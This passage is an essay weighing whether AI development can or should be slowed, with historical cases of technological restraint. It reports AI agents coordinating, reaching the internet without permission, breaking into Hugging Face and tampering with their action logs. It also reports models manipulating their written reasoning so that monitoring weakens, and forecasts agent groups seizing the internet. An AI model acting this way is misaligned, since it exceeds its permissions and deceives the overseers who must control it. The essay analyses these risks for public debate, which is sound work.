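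### Why Pachocki and Amodei want to slow down

Pachocki expects, based on OpenAI's internal results, that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. Pachocki worries most that safety may not keep up. The central problem is alignment, getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards. Developers can reward good behavior in training, but the system may behave differently in situations the training didn't cover, and no satisfactory theory predicts when it will.

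Developers therefore have to watch what their systems do. OpenAI relies mainly on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less dependable, partly because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning and are better at manipulating what they do write. Pachocki concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards.

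Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. One is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. He thinks this process, if left unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.

The other reason is an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. About 1,200 of its agents that were supposed to be taking separate cybersecurity tests coordinated with one another, reached the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

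Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries about what a more capable group of agents with similar motives could do. He thinks that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. This is a forecast, and the incident isn't evidence of how quickly such abilities will grow. But it shows that agents can do serious things that nobody asked them to do, which makes rapid growth in their abilities more dangerous.

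People proposed a pause in 2023, but Amodei thinks it made little sense then because developers wouldn't have known how to use the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. Amodei believes that even one or two extra years of such work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

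This is a good reason to think that a year of alignment research is worth more now than it was in 2023. But time has uses besides alignment research. Favaro and Clark point out that past systems for verifying arms agreements, and the trust they required, took decades to build. Governments could have started on something similar for AI in 2023, however primitive the models were.

Pachocki considers the need for defenses the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. For example, a model that finds security holes can help a hospital close them before an attacker gets in. Chan and colleagues agree that attack and defense might keep pace with each other in largely digital areas. In biology, by contrast, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person after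 another. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow processes outside the laboratory to limit AI's effects, but in this case those processes would delay the protection more than the threat.

### The case for stopping

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, think that slowing down isn't enough. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow an AI system through training instead of designing it, and so can't choose exactly what goals it will have. They argue that a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at practically every intellectual task, would pursue whatever goals its training produced. It would probably kill everyone, even without hating anyone, because people would be in its way or because it would use the resources they need to live for something else.

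Engineers usually make things safe by learning from failures, as bridge builders have learned from bridges that fell down. Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody would survive the first failure of a superintelligence to learn from it, and they want an international treaty to stop anyone from building one. They consider controlling a superintelligence much harder than creating it, so they expect natural difficulty to delay the safety work longer than it delays superintelligence itself.

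The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is more limited. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. It doesn't ask for limits on less capable AI. Hinton and Bengio signed it.

Amodei thinks stopping or pausing AI is neither feasible nor desirable. Authoritarian states might build it first, the world would lose great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely.

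Much of this disagreement is about whether experiments on today's models can teach developers enough about far smarter ones. Amodei compares the models of 2023 to bacteria, but Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that today's models are like bacteria compared with a superintelligence. Pachocki's account of how systems fail in unfamiliar situations gives this reply some support. Amodei's plan looks more promising for the next few generations of models, which will probably resemble current ones, than for a far smarter system.

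### Whether developers gain from the alarm

Several people who warn that AI is moving too fast also sell it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but objects that all of his proposals benefit Anthropic and that he isn't worried enough to delay selling the company's shares to the public. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department and writes that the word "frontier" in Amodei's title "functions like a moat". Rules that slow everyone down can protect whoever is ahead, and a company that warns its product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. Amodei's essay gives the objection some support, since it promises that frontier developers would keep their commercial advantage under coordinated pacing.

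A financial interest is a good reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. Good published the argument decades before any frontier developers existed. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop the companies' most ambitious work, which investors would not welcome. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission, though a chief executive is not the best witness to that. Jacob Coxon may be a better one. According to Trent, Coxon resigned from Anthropic shortly before Amodei's essay appeared, and said that the people building these systems "earnestly believe" that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. They could still be wrong, even if they are sincere.

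The objection is stronger against the companies' data. Nearly all the automation figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, and outsiders can't easily check them. Anthropic redacted from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers go faster.

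The companies also keep working on what they warn about. Pachocki doesn't claim that greatly accelerating AI research is the right collective choice for researchers. But OpenAI directs its research toward recursive self-improvement because he and his colleagues believe a company that doesn't will fall behind.

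## The view that deliberate restraint will not hold

Many people think that countries, like AI companies, would lose too much by holding back while their rivals go ahead. They believe that a technology arrives once it is feasible and valuable, whatever anyone prefers, which is a form of technological determinism. If they are right, only natural difficulty limits the pace of AI development, and nobody can slow it further by choice.

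### Inventions that several people made at once

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that people discover technologies in an order they didn't choose and can't change. It cites near-simultaneous inventions as evidence. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in February 1876, Bell's applying for a patent and Gray's giving notice of an almost identical design. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminum. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran his first jet engine in March 1937, a month before Frank Whittle ran one in Britain.

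Sociologists made this argument long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they thought an invention was inevitable once its preconditions were in place and didn't depend on any single inventor. Kelly (2010) quotes one of their examples, the electric railroad, which at least six men claimed to have invented. Ogburn and Thomas asked whether it wasn't inevitable once railroads and electric motors existed.

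In 1961 the sociologist Robert K. Merton went further and proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiple, and that those made only once need a special explanation. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts Merton's example of Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's discoveries were still unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again.

These cases are good evidence that the world rarely depends on one inventor. If Bell had abandoned his telephone, Gray would still have had one. But a list of coincidences doesn't show how common they are, as Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*. Researchers who counted them among all discoveries in a field found that they were rare. In structural biology, where scientists register almost every protein structure they work out, separate teams had worked on the same structure in 2.9% of cases. For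 American patents, Clancy puts the share at about 0.02%.

Clancy uses such rates to estimate how likely it is that someone else would make a discovery if the original discoverer gave up. If the chance is 3% each year, the chance that nobody makes the discovery within 20 years is 0.97^20, or 54%. If many people can see that an idea will be important, the yearly chance might be 10%, and the chance that nobody makes it within 20 years falls to 12%. Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* cites surveys of hundreds of technologies in which almost all had more than one independent inventor, which may be because the surveys covered only significant technologies.

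Few inventions have looked as important in advance as AI does. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the compute to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. If any one company stopped now, others would very probably build what it had planned.

### One refusal and a shared refusal

Determinists need more than this, though. Bell and Gray both wanted to build a telephone, and nobody had asked them not to. Their race is evidence about what happens when one competitor drops out and the rest carry on, but it offers little evidence about competitors who hold back together or a law that binds all of them. If one shop closes on Sundays, its customers go next door, but not if every shop in town is closed.

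The lists also contain only things that somebody invented, so a list of 148 inventions can't show how many feasible ones nobody has made. The record of technologies that people chose not to pursue is a better test.

Even inventions that nobody opposes can arrive late. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of a mold on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. According to (Roughly) Daily, the scientific and technological ingredients of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes thought of combining them. These cases are evidence against the general rule that a valuable technology arrives as soon as it can. They don't predict a similar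 delay for AI, which has far more money and attention than penicillin had in 1930.

### The Mechanize essay

In an essay for the company Mechanize, Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people have held back some technologies, but they expect AI to be different. They argue that countries can do without nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job at a similar cost. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. Human cloning is, in their view, a weaker counterexample than it seems, because it would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a large competitive advantage, and only about one generation has passed since it became feasible.

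Proponents of this view conclude that attempts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages, and that AI that could do any job would offer both.

This claim is more careful than saying that every feasible technology arrives, but it is hard to test. Whenever people forgo a technology, a determinist can answer that the advantage was too small or that not enough time has passed. Barnett and colleagues would have made a stronger case if they had said how large the advantage must be and how long a refusal must last before it counts against their view.

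They also have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces and training data to enable "the full automation of the economy", according to its launch statement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *You Better Mechanize*. Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* reports that the company works with leading AI labs. The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. It suits the founders to believe that somebody will automate all work anyway, because their company's contribution then seems to make little difference. Their historical cases are still worth answering.

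### Rivalry between states

Amodei reached a similar conclusion, with much less enthusiasm, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He called the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable", eight months before he asked for a slower pace. He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that AI almost emerges by itself from the right data and enough computation, and that if one company didn't build it, others would do so nearly as fast. He also argued that if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian states would continue. He couldn't see how to persuade them to stop, since AI is so valuable and nobody has a meaningful way to enforce an agreement.

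Unlike the history of the telephone, this argument is about shared refusal, which Amodei thinks too few countries would join. But that judgment is about governments and enforcement as they stood in early 2026, and it would change if countries found reliable ways to check on one another's AI projects.

Even then, Amodei saw room for "a slight moderation" of the pace. Democracies could deny authoritarian states advanced chips and the equipment to make them, which would set those states back by a few years. The democracies could then use part of their lead to build AI more carefully, for example by taking an extra year when they were two years ahead. This plan assumes governments can delay AI by years, at least in other countries. His later call for pacing is therefore less of a reversal than the words "fundamentally untenable" suggest.

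Grace had already questioned the assumption that rivalry between the United States and China rules out a slowdown. If only the fear that China would go ahead keeps the United States from limiting AI, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

### When racing pays

Grace also doubts that rivals always gain by racing. She starts with an ordinary arms race between two players. Building weapons costs 1 unit, and a player who builds while the other doesn't takes 10 units from the other. She then adds a danger: if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe in which both players lose 10 units and nobody wins anything. The first player can expect these results on average:

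| | Ordinary arms race | With a 50% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player builds | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first player builds | +9 | −1 |
| Only the second player builds | −10 | −10 |
| Both players build | −1 | −6 |

In the ordinary arms race, each player does better by building, whatever the other does. With the added danger, each does better by building if the other builds (−6 rather than −10) and by holding back if the other holds back (0 rather than −1). An agreement to hold back would depend more on trust than on punishment, since neither player could gain by breaking it.

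A 50% risk is much higher than most estimates for AI. Grace reports that in surveys, the median machine learning researcher put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5% to 10%. With her numbers, a player gains by building alone whenever the risk is below 45%, so at the researchers' estimates the players would be in an ordinary arms race.

But Grace made up the numbers to illustrate the point, and the threshold depends heavily on them. If each player lost 100 units in a catastrophe instead of 10, building alone would stop being worthwhile at a risk of about 8%. Whether rivals hold back therefore depends partly on how likely and how bad they think a catastrophe would be. New evidence could change their minds, and they can both fear a catastrophe without liking or trusting each other's values.

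### Stopping, delaying and changing a technology

Determinists often conflate three claims: that people can't stop a technology, that they can't delay it, and that they can't change its form. The evidence for these claims varies widely.

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated a version of the claim about stopping, in a passage that Grace quotes. He conjectured that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. This may well be true of AI. But the conjecture has no deadline, so someone who wants to control the pace of AI development can accept it and still support a delay of a century.

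Barnett and colleagues accept that restraint can cause delay. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can slow. One of their examples of failed restraint is the American government's attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, which they say collapsed within five years. Five years would be a long time in AI, since Amodei now thinks that even one or two could greatly reduce the risk.

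Grace suspects that people who discuss AI tend to treat a temporary delay as no delay at all. A one-year delay gives eight billion people another year each, and only a few of them need to spend it making AI safer for the delay to matter. Public opinion and international relations can also change in that time, which might make a longer delay possible.

How long a pause delays AI progress depends on who joins it. If only the leading developer stops and the next one is six months behind, the frontier stays where it is for about six months. If the five leading developers stop, it stays there until the sixth catches up. So an agreement that leaves some developers out can still delay progress, though not by much if those developers are close behind.

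Barnett and colleagues are much less flexible about the form AI will take. They think companies will inevitably build systems that replace workers, not just tools that assist them. For example, a person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. This is a good reason to expect that somebody will build the robots if they work and are cheap enough, but it leaves largely open how they will work and how safe they will be. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, Drago argues that people can advance safer or more beneficial technologies ahead of more dangerous ones, an approach called differential technological development. Drago also founded a company, Workshop Labs.

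The history of divided science supports Drago on the details. Clancy describes how World War I cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side, and the two sides' papers grew less alike until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians worked extensively in areas that Americans had largely neglected. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked one of them about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, and learned that Soviet scientists had done a great deal of work on such problems. Clancy concludes that the main lines of scientific and technical knowledge would develop in much the same way whoever did the work, but the smaller branches might not.

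Some small design choices in AI matter for safety. When OpenAI released its early reasoning model o1-preview, it hid the model's written-out reasoning from users. Pachocki explains that OpenAI did this mainly to avoid pressure to train the reasoning itself, since such training could teach a model to conceal bad intentions. Another company might have shown users the full reasoning and then trained the model to make it look good.

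Developers also choose which abilities to work on. Pachocki believes OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research with more focus, but the company gives priority to automating AI research, including alignment research. OpenAI chose this more dangerous option under pressure from competition. Its models have still produced groundbreaking mathematics, which suggests that a developer can't easily hold back one ability while general training improves the rest.

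## What held back past technologies, difficulty or choice

To find out what held back a technology, we can ask how hard it was, how much people stood to gain from it, whether anyone who could have gone ahead chose not to, and what happened in the end. Slow progress is evidence of natural difficulty only if people were really trying, and the absence of a technology isn't evidence of restraint unless somebody could have built it and had a reason to want it.

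### The first atomic bombs

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, told a scientific meeting in England that anyone who expected to use atomic energy was "talking moonshine". *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes the remark in full. Rutherford was speaking only of the means and knowledge available at the time, though people now remember the remark as a failed prediction. An experiment in his laboratory the year before had given him good reason for doubt. Two researchers had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Each split released a lot of energy, but so few protons hit an atom that the machine used far more energy than the splits released.

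Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently left Germany, thought about Rutherford's remark while walking around London that fall. As he recalled in *England 1933*, it occurred to him that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. If an atom that absorbed one neutron released two, those could set off two more atoms, then four, then eight. Szilard didn't know of any element that behaved this way, but he patented the idea and asked the British authorities to keep the patent secret.

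At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered that neutrons can split uranium. Leo Szilard then asked physicists in America and France not to publish their measurements of the neutrons released, but the French team published in the spring of 1939. In 1940, Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi to keep a measurement of a reactor material secret. German physicists got the same measurement wrong and settled on a material that was much harder to obtain, though historians disagree about how much this slowed them down.

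According to Badash and colleagues, most nuclear physicists in 1939 thought a nuclear weapon was a problem for the next generation. The United States exploded one six years later. Rutherford had judged the methods known to him correctly, but the discovery of fission made them irrelevant. Experts usually estimate how hard something is by assuming a particular way of doing it, so a new method can suddenly make an estimate wrong after years of being right.

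After 1939 the main obstacle to building an atomic bomb was the scarcity of fissile material, the kinds of uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. Nobody had more than traces of it. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) puts US spending on the bomb through 1945 at about $1.9 billion in the money of the time. Some 80% went to the plants that made fissile material, and only 4% to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. The project grew to 125,000 workers in under two years. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, it cost nearly as much as all the small arms the country bought for the war, excluding ammunition. A rich government in a hurry could therefore overcome the scarcity in about three years by spending heavily.

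The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb. Wellerstein notes in *Nuclear Proliferation* that American officials knew by the end of 1944 that the German program was insubstantial, but by then they were worried about the Soviet Union. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos once he learned that there was no German bomb to deter. The project continued without him, much as the telephone would have been invented without Bell.

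### Designing a bomb and building one

American officials tried to prolong the scarcity by securing the rights to all significant known uranium deposits. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb. A 1949 American intelligence report gave mid-1953 as the most likely date. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb a few months after that report, four years after the first American test.

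In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, began an experiment to find out how much protection secrecy gave. It asked two physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a bomb from published sources, and a third joined them in 1965. The laboratory let them communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that no one's facial expression could give away an answer. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published the declassified records of this "Nth Country Experiment", the physicists finished a credible design within three years. They later learned that their bomb would have been roughly as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

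Nobody built the bomb the physicists designed, though. The report on the experiment listed plutonium as the main expense. A typical plant to produce it would cost $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. The physicists also had an advantage over the Manhattan Project's scientists because they knew from the start that a bomb was possible. James Frank, a Livermore weapons designer who presented the results, placed them in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same.

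In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that building a bomb also depends on tacit knowledge, which no document can pass on. Their main evidence is how long it took to copy the first bombs. In June 1945, the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that excellent Soviet physicists with Stalin's full support still needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Manhattan Project, even though British scientists had worked on the original bomb.

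If such skills die with the people who have them, countries that stopped designing nuclear weapons for a generation would partly "uninvent" them, and a later government would have to relearn much of the work. MacKenzie and Spinardi don't claim this would make the world safe, since a group willing to take shortcuts might still build a crude device fairly quickly.

The copying times are weaker evidence than they look, because the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country that the war had wrecked. Missing tacit knowledge and scarce material both caused delay, and we can't tell from the history how much each contributed. Still, the Soviet copy and the Livermore experiment both suggest that once a few talented people can work out a design for themselves, keeping it secret does little, and most of the remaining difficulty is in factories and workshops.

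### Why only nine countries have nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and he feared that a president in the 1970s might face 15, 20 or 25 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). In 2026 there are nine, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

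Kennedy's forecast had a solid basis. A month earlier, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had given him a secret study of eight countries that might get nuclear weapons by 1973. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk for the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, lists them in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had nuclear weapons by 1973. India and South Africa built them later, and South Africa then gave its weapons up. The other four never built any, although all were rich and technically advanced.

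Other forecasters made the same mistake. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defense minister, wrote that no country had yet resisted building the bomb once it was physically able to. That was a fair summary at the time, but the record was very short. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, the CIA listed ten more countries that might follow, but only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did.

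*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons program. Fourteen went no further, seven started a program but didn't get a weapon, and ten got weapons they could deliver. Other countries helped stop some of the seven unsuccessful programs. Israel, for example, bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007.

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that most countries were able to build a bomb, which would mean that difficulty doesn't explain these numbers. Kemp studied how twenty countries developed the gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium, and concluded that nearly every state could now build a basic one without foreign help or restricted parts. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Countries such as Italy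 and Sweden developed centrifuges but did not go on to build bombs. Running a research program competently is the one part that remains hard, and Kemp thinks this difficulty is why Libya and possibly Iraq failed.

Kemp attributes the restraint mostly to politics. A country with no serious enemy gains little from a bomb and could lose its trade and good relations with the United States. Robichaud describes how the great powers encouraged restraint by protecting allies that did not build a bomb, restricting nuclear exports and threatening sanctions. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was weak at first, and Robichaud compares it to a white picket fence. Governments took about three decades to strengthen it, usually acting after a shock such as the Indian test. Kennedy's warning may have helped prevent the spread of the bomb that he predicted, because the United States and the Soviet Union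 began to work together against it when they saw it coming.

Difficulty made limits on nuclear weapons easier to enforce. Highly enriched uranium and plutonium come from special plants, which inspectors can visit and exporters can refuse to equip. Governments could therefore use fissile material as a point of control, and some people hope advanced chips can serve the same purpose for AI. But a point of control can weaken as technology improves. Kemp warns that a secret centrifuge program is enormously difficult to detect.

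The record fits poorly with the argument of Barnett and colleagues, who use nuclear weapons as an example of a technology too valuable to restrain. They can reply that the countries with the most to gain did build them, and that American protection gave Germany and Japan a substitute, so those two had less reason to build their own than it seemed. Both points are fair, but they make the conclusion much less fatalistic, because if an alliance can reduce a country's need for the most powerful weapon in the world, then incentives depend partly on policy.

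Restraint did much less to slow the countries that were already racing. When the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union had about 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other. This makes the comparison with AI less encouraging, since the United States and China, which lead in AI, are more like the two superpowers than like Sweden. Even the restraint shown by other countries isn't secure. Great Decisions (2026) describes the system that keeps many more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons as voluntary self-restriction, which lasts only while countries feel safer with it than without it. *Navigating the New Nuclear Map* reports persistent public support in South Korea, Poland and elsewhere for getting nuclear weapons or sharing an ally's. SIPRI expects the world's stock of warheads, about 12,200 in January 2026, to start growing again after decades of decline.

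### Fusion power

Fusion is the clearest case of natural difficulty, because nobody has tried to hold it back. It releases energy by joining light atoms, as the sun does. The United States exploded a full-scale hydrogen bomb in 1952, which showed that people could release this energy. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, who led India's atomic program, predicted at a United Nations conference that people would learn to control its release within two decades. More than seventy years later, nobody sells electricity from fusion.

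Fusion fuel has to be hotter than the center of the sun and stay hot and dense long enough to release more energy than was used to heat it. In 1997 the European reactor JET produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from about 24 megawatts of heating. In December 2022 an American laser laboratory became the first to get more energy out of the fuel than the lasers had put in, 3.15 megajoules from 2.05. But the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the experiment as a whole returned about 1% of the energy it used. ITER, a giant reactor that governments representing about half of humanity are building in France, grew out of a proposal that the American and Soviet leaders discussed in 1985. Under the schedule its managers announced in 2024, it will start running on its full fuel mixture in 2039.

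Lack of money explains part of the delay in fusion power. In 1976 American planners estimated how soon they could build a fusion power plant at several levels of spending, and at the lowest level they expected never to have one. Congress later spent less than that. Governments could wait because coal, gas and ordinary nuclear power were already supplying electricity, so the low spending reflected weak demand rather than a decision to hold the technology back.

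In the thirty years after the late 1960s, fusion researchers improved the usual measure of performance, which combines the fuel's temperature, its density and how long it holds its heat, by a factor of roughly ten thousand. They had started so far from the goal that even this didn't produce a power plant. Unlike fusion researchers, AI developers can sell a product that falls short of their goal. An AI model that does two thirds of a job well may have millions of customers, whose payments help to fund the next model, while a reactor that gets two thirds of the way to breaking even on energy has none.

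### Biological weapons

Researchers disagree about what has kept biological weapons rare. Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, describes the usual account, that dangerous organisms are easy to find and modern science has simplified experiments that once took great skill. An American commission relied on this account in 2008 when it predicted an attack by 2013, most likely with a biological weapon, but no mass biological attack followed.

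*Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) argues that difficulty held back bioweapons programs. In past programs, including the American and Soviet ones, gathering the necessary information and expertise did not guarantee success. Scientists also had to share their working habits and learn from one another, and many programs were bad at this. Smaller efforts, such as those of South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, had the same problem. Secrecy made it worse, because people who are hiding their work can't freely ask for help. In a 2015 book with the same title, Ouagrham-Gormley concludes that such programs are slow and expensive and rarely achieve what their sponsors expect, however much they spend.

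A January 2024 podcast summary (George Mason University, 2024) reports her view that new tools, including AI, don't remove the barrier because using them takes new expertise. AI has become far more capable since then, so her view needs fresh evidence, but the historical argument doesn't depend on it.

Governments also chose to limit biological weapons. President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969, when its budget was $300 million a year, according to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*. The convention followed in 1972 and banned the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons. CISSM, a security research center at the University of Maryland, says that American and Soviet negotiators removed both the ban on research and the compliance inspections that an earlier British draft had included.

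The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons program at the end of 1971, just before signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The program violated the treaty from the time it took effect in 1975. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that historians still don't know why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons or whom it meant to use them against. Russian officials admitted to the program for a few years in the 1990s, but Russia now denies that it existed.

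The Soviet program counts against a simple version of either explanation. The government wanted to cheat and faced no inspections, so the treaty didn't restrain it. It also persisted despite the difficulty, even if that difficulty reduced what the money achieved. For terrorists and small states, Ouagrham-Gormley's account is more convincing, because many of them never accepted any restraint. The United States probably found biological weapons easier to give up because they were unreliable and it already had nuclear ones.

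### When biologists held back

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, producing what is called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus into a type of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg put off the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain kinds of work with recombinant DNA.

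As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued detailed rules in 1976. Officials loosened them over the following years as the experiments proved safer than people had feared. By 1982 Americans could buy human insulin made by bacteria.

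The moratorium was a real case of restraint. The work was feasible, and ambitious scientists wanted to do it, but they waited. However, they agreed to resume after only about seven months, and few companies yet had money at stake. Everyone involved could also expect to get what they wanted eventually. The moratorium is therefore better evidence that a field can pause to work out safety rules than that it can give up a line of research.

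Human cloning has been delayed much longer. The Scottish team that cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996 started with 277 reconstructed eggs and got one lamb. Scientists have since cloned monkeys, as well as human embryos for research, but nobody has shown that a cloned child exists. Many countries ban the attempt, though the United States has no federal law against it. The failure rate explains much of the restraint, because a doctor who tried would probably cause many miscarriages and might produce very sick children. Few people want a clone badly enough to accept that, so Barnett and colleagues are right that cloning hardly tests whether people can resist a large advantage.

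Editing an embryo's genes, which makes changes the child can pass on to later generations, is easier to attempt. At a summit in 2015, organizers from the scientific academies of several countries called it irresponsible to try until researchers had dealt with the safety problems and society broadly agreed to it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV, and a third child was born later. Other scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

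One small team broke the norm within three years, but the norm did better at limiting later breaches, since no rush of imitators followed. Whether that counts as success depends on the technology. Editing three children was serious for them and their families, but it didn't endanger anyone else. A norm that is broken once every few years would be useless against a technology that could do global harm the first time it was used.

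That concern led 38 scientists to publish a warning in the journal *Science* in December 2024. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but living things use only one of them. Biologists have considered building bacteria entirely from the opposite forms. The 38 scientists, some of whom had worked toward this goal, wrote that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognize such bacteria. They asked researchers not to create the bacteria, and funders not to pay for the attempt, unless strong evidence showed that the danger was not real.

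The scientists who called for restraint on mirror bacteria also thought that such bacteria were probably at least ten years away. Nobody can yet tell whether the restraint works, because the difficulty of making the bacteria would have produced the same result. Starting early may still help, because people give up a plan more easily than a product, and no company, career or army yet depends on mirror bacteria.

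### How the choice of cases affects the answer

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for more cases of this kind. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* describes three that it has investigated:

- **Geoengineering**, which would cool the planet artificially, might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has inhibited the experiments that would have to come first.
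- **Nuclear power** might have been worth $1 billion to $10 billion a year to countries that turned against it, and saved 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. Local opposition grew into national movements, helped by accidents.
- **Vaccine challenge trials**, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly, might have saved 100,000 to a million lives from COVID-19. AI Impacts blames an imbalance in the incentives of ethics boards. People would hold a board responsible for a volunteer's death, but not for deaths that a faster trial would have prevented.

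The estimates are very rough, but they make it hard to argue that people never give up anything valuable. They also show that restraint can be a mistake. If the figures for challenge trials are even close to correct, not running the trials led to far more deaths than it prevented.

AI Impacts lists 14 further cases, from airships to human genetic engineering, that it has not investigated. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone passed up substantial value out of concern for harm to others. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, describes a looser criterion that requires only hesitation or caution, so more cases will count as successes. The list can't show how often restraint works, because the group was looking for restraint when it compiled the cases. The determinists' lists of simultaneous inventions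 have the opposite bias.

A fairer test would use a list made before the results were known. McNamara's 1963 study comes close. It named eight countries that could build nuclear weapons and might want to, and more than sixty years later, four of them still haven't built any. The list is short and the countries influenced one another, so 50% isn't a reliable general rate of restraint. But the results don't fit either the claim that nobody resists or the claim that people can always choose to stop.

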